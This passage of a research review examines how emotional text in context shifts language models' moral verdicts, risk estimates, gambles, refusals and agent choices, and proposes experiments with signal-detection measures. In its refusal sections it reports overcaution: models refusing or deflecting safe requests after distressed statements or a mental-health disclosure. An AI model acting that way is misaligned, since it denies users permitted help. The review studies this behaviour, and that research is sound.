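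Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, avoided the problem of participants seeing every version by showing each of their 132 participants just one version of each of 20 dilemmas. On average, 57% chose to break a moral rule in the original versions, and an emotional description raised this by 10.5 points (95% interval 4 to 18).

The emotion here is clearly integral. In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help." The screams make the danger more vivid and suggest that the hostages are alive and suffering now, so a person who becomes more willing to act has not been misled by an irrelevant mood.

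Nearly all of the 22 models tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also moved toward breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer tested two other kinds of change, spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule and replacing strangers with family. Most shifts across the three kinds were between 5 and 15 points. Family ties had the largest effect on people, while stated benefits had the largest effect on most models.

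Emotional content can shift people's and models' verdicts by similar amounts on average, but in different dilemmas. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, adding "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed the choice of some GPT and Claude models. In dilemmas about assisted dying, descriptions of agony shifted people's verdicts but not those of most models. Across the 20 dilemmas, the correlation between the shifts in people's verdicts and in GPT-5.1's was only 0.11. With so few dilemmas, even a correlation of 0.4 could be due to chance, so the result shows no clear agreement but doesn't prove a difference.

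Larger models shifted more, the opposite of Saim and Jiang's result. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters shifted by an average of 4.6 points after emotional descriptions, and the two with more than 100 billion by 9.2. It would be good if larger models responded more to suffering that a decision could relieve and less to feelings that don't bear on the decision. But two large models are weak evidence of a trend, and the studies used different dilemmas and ways of adding emotion.

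Sauter and Schirmer also provide the labels needed to interpret a result from Shaw and colleagues, who didn't interpret the direction of shifts in ambiguous dilemmas because neither action is clearly moral. Their dilemmas come from the same collection, and its label counts show that in 535 of the 680, only the second action breaks the rule the dilemma tests. Unpleasant stories made all four models 1 to 4 points less likely to choose the first action than neutral stories did, and the differences were significant in Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1. An unrelated unpleasant story therefore seems to push models slightly toward breaking the rule, the same direction as a description of the hostages' screams.

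That overlap is a reason to test both kinds of emotion on the same dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no condition with morally irrelevant changes. The hostage case could have four versions:

| Added sentence | Role of the sentence |
|---|---|
| The hostages can be heard screaming on a recording. | Relevant emotion |
| The hostages can be heard talking on a recording. | Control for the recording |
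| Screams from a horror film can be heard through the wall. | Unrelated emotion |
| Talk from a cooking show can be heard through the wall. | Control for the noise |

If a model separates relevant from irrelevant emotion, its verdict should shift between the first two versions but not between the last two. If the verdict shifts equally in both pairs, the model is probably responding to the word "screams", regardless of who is screaming. Comparing the pairs would be more informative than finding low overall sensitivity to emotion, which could also result from ignoring the hostages.

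The distinction also limits what follows from *Bad company corrupts good morals* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that most of the models tested did worse on moral questions after negative stories, but those stories described wrongdoing and the study had no neutral ones.

### Same considerations, different verdict

The most encouraging evidence comes from a newer study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, which reused Shaw and colleagues' 30 stories. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 short moral cases with the help of GPT-5.4 and put a randomly chosen story before each. They asked eight models to identify the morally relevant features of each case rather than give a verdict. They then converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and used these to measure how similar the answers were with and without the story.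 The stories often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed similar in all eight models.

This finding and the earlier ones could both be true, although Kilov and colleagues present them as contrary. A model can identify that an act broke a promise and spared someone pain, with or without reading an unpleasant story first, but give the broken promise more weight after the story. Shaw and colleagues found something like this on Reddit posts. They used a classifier to score the models' explanations for moral themes such as harm, fairness and loyalty, and the scores typically moved by less than two points, even though Qwen3-4B's verdicts moved by 26. The models wrote their verdict before the explanation, so the explanation may have justified a verdict that the story had already shifted.

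If the models list the same features of a case regardless of the story in context, it is less likely that the stories simply confused them about what happened. This suggests that any change in verdict arises between noticing the considerations and weighing them. A stable list can't show that the verdicts are stable, and a general similarity score could miss the loss of one decisive feature from a long list.

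The newest models whose verdicts have been tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, date from late 2025. The strongest model to give a verdict after reading Shaw and colleagues' stories was GPT-4.1. A further test could ask newer models for a verdict as well as a list of features on each of the 1,000 cases, after either an unpleasant story or a neutral one, to see whether they still judge more harshly after an unpleasant story or have learned to ignore it.

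## Testing risk estimates and gambles

Suppose a homeowner consults an assistant that has just summarized a news story about a fatal train crash. The homeowner might ask it to estimate the chance of a flood in the next ten years. They might ask whether to take $200 for certain or a 25% chance of $1,000, which is a gamble with known odds. Or they might ask it to recommend whether to buy flood insurance. The crash is irrelevant to all three questions, but the story could change one answer without changing the others.

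### Three questions about risk

The gamble's probability is given, so a model can calculate that 25% of $1,000 is $250, which is more than $200. A story that makes the model overestimate the risk of disasters may not affect that calculation. The insurance recommendation depends on the model's risk estimate, the price of the insurance, and how cautiously the model gives advice. If the model recommends insurance whenever its risk estimate is above 10%, a shift from 9% to 11% changes the recommendation, but a larger shift from 4% to 8% does not.

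Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave 54 models surveys about their willingness to take risks, choices between lotteries and sure payments, and dilemmas people had written about their own lives, such as whether to start a new career. Among the 29 models that answered coherently enough to score, survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery choices did not. With prizes of $10, models often treated the lottery as a math problem and chose the higher expected value, which is the average payout over many plays. As a result, models that gave very different advice made similar lottery choices unless the prizes were $1,000 or more. These results show differences between models rather than shifts caused by a story, but they suggest that a null result on small gambles is weak evidence about advice.

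How models rate feelings can also differ from how they choose. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine models how it would feel to win or lose various sums, and eight rated gains as more intense than equal losses. That asymmetry largely disappeared when the models chose whether to gamble. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure sum, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. When the two were equal, most models gambled on 11% to 38% of trials. Emotional text therefore has the most room to affect choices between options of equal expected value.

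A test can ask a model for both a risk estimate and an action. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models rate the danger in simulated triage, investment and drone-flying tasks, then choose how cautiously to act. They fitted a curve for each model relating its danger ratings to its actions. The same method could show how a sad story affects a model's choices. If the story raises the danger rating from 50 to 60, and the model then acts as it normally does at 60, the story changed the estimate. If the rating stays at 50 but the model acts more cautiously, the story changed how much danger the model accepts. Giving a rating might influence the action, so some runs should ask only for the action.

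### Fear, anger and a sure sum

The most detailed study of emotion in models' gambles comes from Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*. Norbert Schwarz, who helped develop affect-as-information, is a co-author. A typical question offers $20 for certain or a 40% chance of $55. The gamble is worth $22 on average, so the difference in expected value, ΔEV, is +$2. The sure sums ranged from $10 to $100 and the chances from 30% to 70%, with prizes that made the gamble worth 5% to 15% more or less than the sure sum. Tak and colleagues fitted the choices with the curve

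$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tau\,\Delta EV + b)}}$$

where τ is how strongly choices depend on the difference in expected value, and *b* is a general leaning toward or away from gambling. With τ = 2 and *b* = 0, for example, the model takes the $55 gamble 98% of the time. If *b* falls to −4, it takes the same gamble only half the time. If τ falls to zero, the curve is flat and the payoffs make no difference.

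Tak and colleagues set the emotion in two ways. In priming, they prompted the model to pretend to feel an emotion. In steering, they added an emotion vector (a direction that corresponds to an emotion) to the model's internal activations while it produced its answer. The table gives the main results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with step-by-step reasoning turned on.

| Choice and emotion | No added emotion | Priming | Steering |
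|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum or lottery, fear | Follows expected value | Almost never gambles | Gambles less, but still responds to the payoffs |
| Sure sum or lottery, anger | Follows expected value | Gambles more, even when the gamble is worth less | Smaller shift toward gambling |
| Coin flip to win or lose money, fear | Weighs gains and losses about equally | Rejects every gamble | Demands larger gains |
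| Urn with known or unknown odds, sadness | Strongly prefers known odds | Slightly stronger preference | Weaker preference, especially for large prizes |

Under primed fear, the model turned down an even chance of winning $14 or losing $5. Even fear described as "mild" could reduce its gambling on the lotteries to almost nothing. The fitted curve can't show whether the model had become extremely cautious or was ignoring the payoffs, because both produce a flat line near zero.

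Steering had more graded effects. Tak and colleagues measured them with a fuller version of the curve, which replaces ΔEV with

$$w(p)\,G^{\rho} - S^{\rho}, \qquad w(p) = e^{-\beta(-\ln p)^{\alpha}}$$

where *G* is the prize, *p* the chance of winning it and *S* the sure sum. When ρ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. Without added emotion ρ was about 1, and stronger fear steering lowered it from about 0.95 to about 0.8. At 0.95, a 40% chance of $55 is still slightly better than $20. At 0.8, it is worse.

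The function *w*(*p*) is how much weight the model gives a probability. If α and β are both 1, a 60% chance counts as 60%; if β rises to 2, it counts as 36%. When primed with fear, the model gave even high probabilities a low weight. These weights come from the model's choices. The prompt had stated the odds, and nobody asked the model for its own estimate, so the low weights don't necessarily mean it was pessimistic about winning.

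Tak and colleagues cite a human experiment in which sadness made people less averse to unknown odds. Steering Qwen3-4B toward sadness also made it less averse, but priming it with sadness made it more averse. Results for the larger Qwen3-8B were erratic.

The near-total refusal to gamble may also be partly due to the temperature setting. Tak and colleagues used a temperature of zero, so even a modest preference for the sure sum could produce no gambles at all. Sampling several answers per question at a higher temperature would show how much of the drop comes from this setting.

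The human benchmark is also unsettled. Tak and colleagues count a shift as human-like if fear reduces gambling and anger increases it. But Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, cites a recent high-powered experiment in which incidental emotion did not significantly change people's risk preferences.

### Pretending to be afraid

The printed reasoning suggests why priming had such large effects. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, its reasoning began, "The user wants me to pretend to be a human experiencing fear". It then worked out what a frightened person might do and chose the $100.

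In a moral example, Qwen3-4B had to choose between an action that would certainly save one life and another that would save either three or five. The second action saves more lives in either case. The model calculated that it would save 3.5 lives on average, but chose to save one, reasoning that it had been told to pretend to be afraid and "the answer should reflect that".

This is a demand effect, so the result shows how the model acts out fear but is weak evidence about whether a stranger's frightening message would change its choices. A model that follows instructions more faithfully might even show a larger "emotional" effect. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that their priming makes the source of the emotion explicit, and they suggest testing less prominent emotion.

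*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) has the same limitation. Its prompts assigned a model a more positive, neutral or negative outlook on the market, and the model then combined economists' forecasts. The positive outlook led to higher growth forecasts around economic turning points, and the negative one led to higher inflation forecasts. A model could produce both results just by following the instruction.

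Steering avoids the instruction, and the reasoning it produces sounds frightened instead of discussing fear. But researchers induce the emotion directly, so a shift in the model's answers shows what an active fear vector can do, not whether an unrelated message would activate it. High steering strengths can also confuse a model. In one printed trace, Qwen3-8B repeatedly wrote that it was shaking and lost track of the question, so its final choice is poor evidence of caution.

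### Reasoning before answering

Tak and colleagues also tested whether models' choices were consistent. A consistent model gives the same answer when the two options swap places, and if it chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. Models that reasoned step by step scored higher on these tests, and their gambles followed expected value more closely. The choices of models that answered immediately often depended little on expected value. Adding emotion by either method lowered the consistency scores only modestly.

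Reasoning could strengthen the response to emotion. In legal cases, steering models toward anger tended to increase the blame they assigned and the punishment they recommended when reasoning was on. Turning reasoning off weakened, removed or reversed this shift in some models. Tak and colleagues found that steering only the reasoning had broadly similar effects on gambles to steering both the reasoning and the final answer.

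This comparison has a weakness, because a model that hardly responds to payoffs when it isn't reasoning may be responding poorly to everything in the prompt, including the emotion. With priming, reasoning also gives the model more chance to work out what the instruction to act afraid implies. An unrelated story contains no such instruction, so reasoning might instead help a model dismiss the story, as DeepSeek R1 dismissed the pleas in Chun and Elkins's experiment.

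### Patients, buildings and forecasts

Studies of applied risk use more realistic questions, but the emotion usually comes from the case itself. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' messages in a more expressive or more anxious tone, then asked five models whether the patient needed a visit, a test or only care at home. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the tone was more expressive. The rewriting also made the messages more colloquial, and the study had no unemotional rewrite for comparison.

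Some rewrites might have changed the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the rewrite. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B across changes to tone and to the patient's gender, while physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. Selecting cases this way almost guarantees that physicians look consistent, so the models' losses are more informative than the difference between models and physicians.

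A patient's anxiety is relevant to triage, and a good judge should allow for it. *BayesBench* (2026) tested whether models do so, using simulated patients who exaggerated their symptoms, played them down or reported them accurately. The strongest of the seven open models tested came to assign about 80% probability to the patient's true style. But the models did not reliably use that inference to correct their estimates of urgency, so recognizing emotion in a message is not enough to discount it. Stating the inferred style in the prompt helped several of them.

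Zhou's study shows how hard it can be to tell an estimate from a decision. Zhou steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, while it assessed photographs of buildings after earthquakes. Without steering, the model identified 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and raised no false alarms. With a fear vector, it identified 28 of the 37, but Zhou's statistics imply that it also wrongly judged 10 of the 28 other buildings unsafe. A random vector of the same size and a happiness vector had no significant effect.

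Zhou concludes that fear lowered the amount of evidence the model needed before calling a building unsafe, without making it better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. But the results would look the same if fear instead made every building seem more damaged to the model. Steering only the stage that describes the photographs reproduced 94% of the effect, which suggests that much of the change may have come before the decision.

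An emotional news story may change a model's forecast because of its information rather than its tone, so a test of emotion has to separate the two. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that adding factual news improved models' forecasts in some areas and worsened them in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumors and recent events.

### A news-story experiment for models

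No study appears to have repeated Johnson and Tversky's news-story experiment with a language model. The closest test is in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), where models estimate the probability of an outcome with or without a recent example of it. The example is on the same topic as the question, so a higher estimate could be reasonable, and the test does not vary the example's emotional content.

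A direct version could use 40 sets of stories covering ten causes of death. Here is one set:

| Version | Story |
|---|---|
| Sad | Daniel Reyes died of leukemia on Friday, holding his mother's hand. His little brother still sets a place for him at supper, and neighbors weep when they pass the house. |
| Plain notice | Daniel Reyes died of leukemia on Friday, according to the county register. His brother will collect the certificate from the records office, which has moved to the building beside the library. |
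| Happy | Daniel Reyes came home free of leukemia on Friday, holding his mother's hand. His little brother set a place for him at supper, and neighbors cheered when they passed the house. |
| Neutral | Daniel Reyes filed a leukemia leaflet on Friday, according to the county library. His brother will collect the copies from the records office, which has moved to the building beside the park. |

The plain notice reports the same death as the sad story, but in unemotional language. It tests whether news of a death alone raises an estimate. Readers may still find the notice somewhat sad, so comparing it with the sad story could understate the effect of emotion.

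None of the stories contains a number, because a number can anchor later estimates, pulling them toward it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tests for this effect with numbers that supposedly come from a random-number generator. Daniel's age, if stated, could similarly influence an estimate of deaths.

The model first checks the story for typing errors, and the same prewritten reply follows in every condition. The model then receives the population of a different county and estimates how many people there will die of one cause next year. The question uses a county because a model may have memorized national totals. For a positive control, the message adds that deaths from that cause have doubled this year.

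Each question needs its own conversation. Marks and Vollberg found that models' ratings of gains and losses became much more proportional to the money when the models rated all the amounts together. A model given ten causes of death at once might similarly adjust its estimates to fit one another, which could hide an effect of the story.

The analysis should use logarithms, as Lerner and Keltner's did. For story set *s* and cause *c*, the effect of sadness is

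$$d_{sc} = \ln(\text{estimate after sad story}) - \ln(\text{estimate after plain notice})$$

with each logarithm averaged over repeated runs. A value of 0.05 means that the estimate is about 5% higher, whether the starting point is 10 or 1,000. Zero has no logarithm, so the prompt should ask for an expected number above zero and allow decimals.

Suppose the leukemia stories produce these results. The numbers are invented, and each is the average estimate after converting back from logarithms.

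| Cause of death in the question | Neutral | Happy | Plain notice | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia | 40 | 38 | 48 | 50.4 |
| Stomach cancer | 30 | 28.5 | 32 | 33.6 |
| House fires | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Falls | 80 | 76 | 80 | 84 |

Compared with the plain notice, the sad story raises every estimate by 5%, so sadness itself has the same effect for every cause, as Johnson and Tversky's theory predicts. Compared with the neutral story, the sad story raises the estimate by 26% for leukemia, 12% for stomach cancer and 5% for fires and falls. News of a death explains the extra increase for the two cancers. Researchers who made only the comparison with the neutral story would wrongly conclude that sadness has more effect on similar risks.

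To test similarity across all 40 sets, researchers can fit

$$d_{sc} = \gamma + \delta M_{sc} + \varepsilon$$

where *M* is 1 if the story and the question concern the same cause and 0 otherwise. The effect of sadness on other risks is γ, the additional effect on the matching risk is δ, and ε is noise. As in the grading test, the analysis should treat each story set as one unit.

Suppose γ is 0.049 and varies between story sets with a standard deviation of 0.12. The 95% interval then runs from about 1% to 9%. If the researchers had decided in advance that an average effect below 10% was too small to matter, they could report that the effect is real but falls below that margin. If δ is zero but varies between sets with a standard deviation of 0.25, its interval extends to about 8% in either direction, so the test could not rule out a modest effect of similarity.

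Adding frightening and angry versions of the stories would test Lerner and Keltner's prediction that the two emotions shift risk estimates in opposite directions.

The same stories could come before a gamble or a request for advice, each in a separate conversation. The gamble should offer a choice between a sure sum and a risky one with the same expected value, and the stakes should be large, such as $5,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $10,000. The request for advice might ask whether the county should spend its safety budget on free smoke alarms or on road repairs. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that much of the variation in models' willingness to take risks depends on the scenario, so the advice test needs several decisions as well as several stories.

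## Testing refusals and agents that act over many steps

A model that decides whether to answer a request also judges the risk that its answer will help someone cause harm. Suppose an assistant working through a company's shared inbox reads one customer's message about a terrifying night in a hospital just before another customer's question. If the assistant refuses more questions after messages like that, a single refusal rate doesn't show whether it has become more cautious about everything or better at recognizing dangerous requests.

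### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose that a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones after neutral messages, but 95% of unsafe requests and 18% of safe ones after unrelated messages expressing distress. Researchers who tested only one kind of request would conclude that distress made the model safer (if they tested unsafe requests) or less useful (if they tested safe ones).

Signal detection theory uses both rates. It assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of danger, usually more for unsafe requests than for safe ones, and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* is the share of safe ones, then

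$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. The sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The threshold, *c*, is lower when the model is more willing to refuse.

| Condition | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
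|---|---|---|---|---|
| After neutral text | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| After distress, as in the example | 95% | 18% | 2.56 | −0.36 |
| If distress had improved sensitivity | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| If distress had reduced sensitivity | 82% | 18% | 1.83 | 0 |

In the example, distress made the model more cautious but no better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The number of extra safe requests it refuses for each extra unsafe one depends on how common unsafe requests are. If 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe, the model refuses five more unsafe requests and 792 more safe ones.

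Explicit instructions seem to mainly shift the threshold for refusing. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt. The average *c* was 0.30 with prompts that emphasized refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasized answering, and every model shifted in the same direction. A model with a *d′* of 2.4 would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones at the first threshold, and 74% and 4% at the second. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on sensitivity. The three strongest models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, too few to conclude much about any one of them. The prompts contained no emotional text, so the study did not test whether a distressing passage might work like an unstated instruction to be careful.

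### When more caution is right

The theory also specifies how far the threshold should move. The best threshold is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{P_{\text{safe}}\,C_{\text{refuse}}}{P_{\text{unsafe}}\,C_{\text{answer}}}$$

where the *P*s are the probabilities that a request is safe or unsafe, $C_{\text{refuse}}$ is the cost of refusing a safe request, and $C_{\text{answer}}$ is the cost of answering an unsafe one. Moving *c* from 0 to −0.36, as in the example, is right if the distressing message multiplies the odds of an unsafe request by about 2.5, or makes a harmful answer 2.5 times as costly.

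A user's own distress can change both the likely intent behind a request and the harm a bad answer could do, while another customer's hospital story changes neither. Someone who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous may be a worried parent, but if the same person has just written that they feel hopeless, self-harm is more likely and a careless answer could lead to a death.

Even then, a bare refusal may be a poor response. Mental health professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) thought refusals could be especially harmful to people already in distress, who might conclude that even the AI doesn't want to help them. *PsychoSafe* (2026) proposes refusals that are clear but supportive, offer a brief calming or self-help step, point to outside help and end with a few kind words. A test that counts only refusals would give the same score to a refusal like this and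 a curt "no".

### Over-refusal after distress

In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether distress leads models to refuse safe requests. They put a first-person statement before each of 128 safe and 128 harmful requests. Each statement had a distressed version, which mentioned racing thoughts, for example, and a calm version. Human and model raters scored the distressed versions 2.7 points higher for distress than the calm ones on a five-point scale.

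Qwen3-8B failed to answer 5.7% of safe requests after calm statements and 22.9% after distressed ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 18.2% and 21.4%. These percentages, averaged across three sources of requests, correspond to 19 more unanswered requests for Qwen after distressed statements and three more for Llama. Qwen's increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but Llama's could easily be. In one published example, Llama explained to a calm user how to write a fictional story that resembles a deception. When the user was distressed, it refused and suggested a mental health professional.

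The results don't show whether Qwen's threshold or its sensitivity changed, because it refused nearly every harmful request in both conditions. A refusal rate of 100% would make *z* infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, as *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) does. With that correction, Qwen's *d′* falls from 4.2 to 3.1 after distress and its *c* from −0.58 to −0.74, which looks mostly like a loss of sensitivity. But if Qwen had also refused the one harmful request it answered after distress, *d′* would have fallen only to 3.5 and *c* to −0.93. A clearer test needs harmful requests that the model usually but not always refuses.

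The measured refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. In a further test, Miao and colleagues wrote the distress into the request itself. Explicit refusals were rare, but 34 of Llama's 124 responses and 36 of Qwen's acknowledged the distress without dealing with the request. By the paper's main measure, Llama left 7% of requests unanswered and Qwen 6%. The paper's more detailed classification, which counts these deflections, implies 33% and 31%. Miao and colleagues didn't test a calm version of the rewritten requests, so we don't know how many of the deflections the distress caused.

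In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) tested agents on 176 harmful tasks and 176 benign counterparts, each requiring several steps. Some prompts began with a bland biography of a project coordinator who likes reading and movies. Others had the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The table gives the refusal rates for two Claude models, with *d′* and *c* calculated from them.

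| Model | Added text | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | None | 88.6% | 19.3% | 2.07 | −0.17 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Biography | 90.3% | 27.8% | 1.89 | −0.36 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Biography and disclosure | 92.0% | 32.4% | 1.86 | −0.47 |
| Opus 4.5 | None | 94.3% | 27.8% | 2.17 | −0.50 |
| Opus 4.5 | Biography | 94.9% | 38.1% | 1.94 | −0.67 |
| Opus 4.5 | Biography and disclosure | 95.5% | 46.0% | 1.80 | −0.80 |

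The bland biography lowered the threshold more than the disclosure did. Without the biography as a control, the disclosure would seem to have more than twice its actual effect. Across all the models, the disclosure's additional effect was usually modest and often not significant after correction for multiple tests. Mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect, so the models may have been responding to mental health in particular.

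Both studies leave the inbox question open, because neither put a stranger's distress before someone else's request. Miao and colleagues tested two small models with the user's own distress and compared it with stated calm instead of neutral text. Yildirim's sentence discloses a fact about the user and expresses little emotion.

### A refusal test for the inbox

Researchers could test this by putting another customer's distressed or neutral message, followed by the same prewritten reply, before each request. They need both safe and unsafe requests, and the safe ones should sound risky enough that the model sometimes refuses them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports from its screening that the models it tested do so well on the classic sets of this kind that there is little left to measure. But on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests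 phrased to sound risky, 23.6% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5 ended in a refusal by the model or a block by its provider's filter.

Researchers should record whether each refusal comes from the model or the provider's filter, because an emotional message could set off the filter without affecting the model's judgment. In the same screening, the filter blocked 794 of 7,664 prompts before Claude Opus 5 could answer, and the model itself refused 790. Searching for stock refusal phrases is also a poor way to count refusals. It gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% when a judge read the responses, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered.

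The neutral messages are essential here because even neutral text can change whether a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that neutral filler text before the request made some models stricter and others more lenient. They calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the requests, keeping together each request's answers under the two conditions.

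With 500 safe and 500 unsafe requests and the refusal rates in the example, the standard error of the change in *c* is about 0.08 before any gain from pairing, so a shift of 0.36 would be easy to detect. The standard error of the change in *d′* is twice as large, so a test that can detect a change in caution may miss an important change in sensitivity.

### What changes over many steps

The same measures apply to an agent deciding whether to act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) counts acting when the agent should as a hit and acting when it shouldn't as a false alarm. A cautious agent therefore has a high *c*, but a model that is cautious about answering requests has a low one, because the formula for requests counts refusals.

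A small change in how an agent acts at each step can add up over a long task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of abandoning the task at each of 20 steps, and a distressing message raises that to 2%. The chance that it abandons the task at some point rises from 18% to 33%. A test of a single step would need thousands of trials to detect the increase from 1% to 2%.

An agent's choices also determine what it learns. If an angry email makes a purchasing agent reject a supplier after one late delivery, the agent will never learn that the next nine would have arrived on time. By the fiftieth step, the email may be a tiny part of the context, but the agent's records still contain only one delivery from that supplier. Feedback can correct an early mistake, but only if the agent keeps trying the alternatives.

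To find out whether an angry email is still affecting an agent directly or through the agent's record of actions and results, researchers could stop the agent halfway, replace the email with a neutral one, and leave the record unchanged. If the agent then behaves like one that never saw the angry email, the email was still having a direct effect. If it continues as before, the effect now comes from the record.

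### Anger in the Iowa Gambling Task

Early choices matter in this way in the Iowa Gambling Task, the game used in Ho and colleagues' study of imagined emotional scenes. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 and repeatedly chooses from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a turn but lose money overall because of penalties, while the other two pay $50 and make money overall. The player isn't told which are which. The score for each block of 20 rounds is the number of choices from good decks minus the number from bad ones, so switching one choice from bad to good adds two points.

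Ho and colleagues ran four small models with three agent designs. The first design gave the model a list of past results, the second had it write brief reasoning before each choice, and the third, called Reflexion, had it keep notes on its strategy and revise them. Each of the 12 combinations of model and design played 18 games after it was asked to imagine something that would make it angry, and 18 matching games without this step.

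Anger had no consistent average effect. Only two of 48 comparisons were statistically significant, about what chance would produce, and both came from the same combination of model and agent. These tests could still have missed real effects. Ho and colleagues calculate that the smallest difference they could reliably detect in a block was 1.2 to 8.0 points, depending on the combination. Some second-block comparisons were less sensitive. For Qwen3-4B with Reflexion, the reported p-value implies that a difference would have had to be about 16 points, or eight of the 20 choices, to be reliably detected.

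The comparison for Qwen2.5-7B with written reasoning is the least informative, although it looks the most sensitive. Without anger, the agent scored exactly zero in both blocks of all 18 games and finished with the money it started with. An agent that took the decks in turn would get the same result. If the agent wasn't responding to wins and losses, its results can't show whether anger affects how agents learn from them.

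Averaged over the 12 combinations, anger lowered the 40-round score by about two points, equivalent to one worse choice in 40. All three Llama agents' scores dropped by four to five points, but none of these drops was significant. A test that pooled the combinations would be better at detecting such a small effect than 12 separate tests, but it should use new games because this pattern was noticed only after the results were known.

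Ho and colleagues also looked for effects of anger in particular circumstances:

- **Exploration.** Among agents that saw a list of past results, anger reduced the number of different decks that the two Qwen models tried in the first ten rounds (*d* of about −0.9 in each). The estimates for the other two models went the other way.
- **Early commitment.** Qwen2.5-7B with the same list first chose one deck three times in a row about 11 rounds sooner when angry (p = 0.0003). GPT-oss-20b did so later.
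- **Response to losses.** After a poor first block, GPT-oss-20b with Reflexion recovered less in the second block when angry. Its choices also followed the decks' past payoffs less closely in rounds 21 to 30.

The early commitment in Qwen2.5-7B is the best-supported effect, because it would remain significant after correcting for more than a hundred tests, but it didn't reliably lead to worse choices later. The result for losses is weaker because anger came before the first block and may have changed which games started poorly, so the poor starts with and without anger may not be comparable. The games without anger had no scene at all, so any of these effects might come from imagining a scene, whatever its emotion.

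These results also show why the whole game should be the unit of analysis. In rounds 21 to 40, GPT-oss-20b with Reflexion and no anger chose good decks about 81% of the time. If its 20 choices had been independent, the standard deviation of scores between games would have been about 3.5 points. It was actually about 11, because once the model settled on a good or bad deck, it tended to stay with it. Counting each choice as a separate observation would make the standard error about three times too small.

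### Slot machines and shopping

An earlier experiment did find that emotional text changed exploration. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, asked GPT-3.5 to write about something that made it sad and anxious, something that made it happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew. With one of these texts in its context, it then chose between two slot machines ten times. The researchers wrote the probability of choosing the first machine as

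$$P = \Phi\left(w_1 V + w_2\frac{V}{TU} + w_3 RU\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *V* is the estimated difference in payout between the machines, *TU* is the total uncertainty about them, and *RU* is how much more uncertain the first machine is than the second. A large $w_1$ means that the model picks whichever machine seems better, a large $w_2$ that its choices become more random as total uncertainty grows, and a large $w_3$ that it seeks out the machine it knows less about.

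After anxious text, GPT-3.5 explored more in both ways, relied less on the machine that seemed better, and won less than after happy text. It makes sense that exploring more reduced its winnings in this game. The machines' average payouts differed far more than a single machine's payouts varied from turn to turn, so one try of each was usually enough to find the better one.

Each condition had only three texts, so the evidence is weaker than it might seem from the 200 games played per text. The comparison between anxious and neutral text is also unclear, because the paper reports "no significant difference" in rewards but gives a p-value of 0.003. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the anxious text was supposedly about the model's own feelings.

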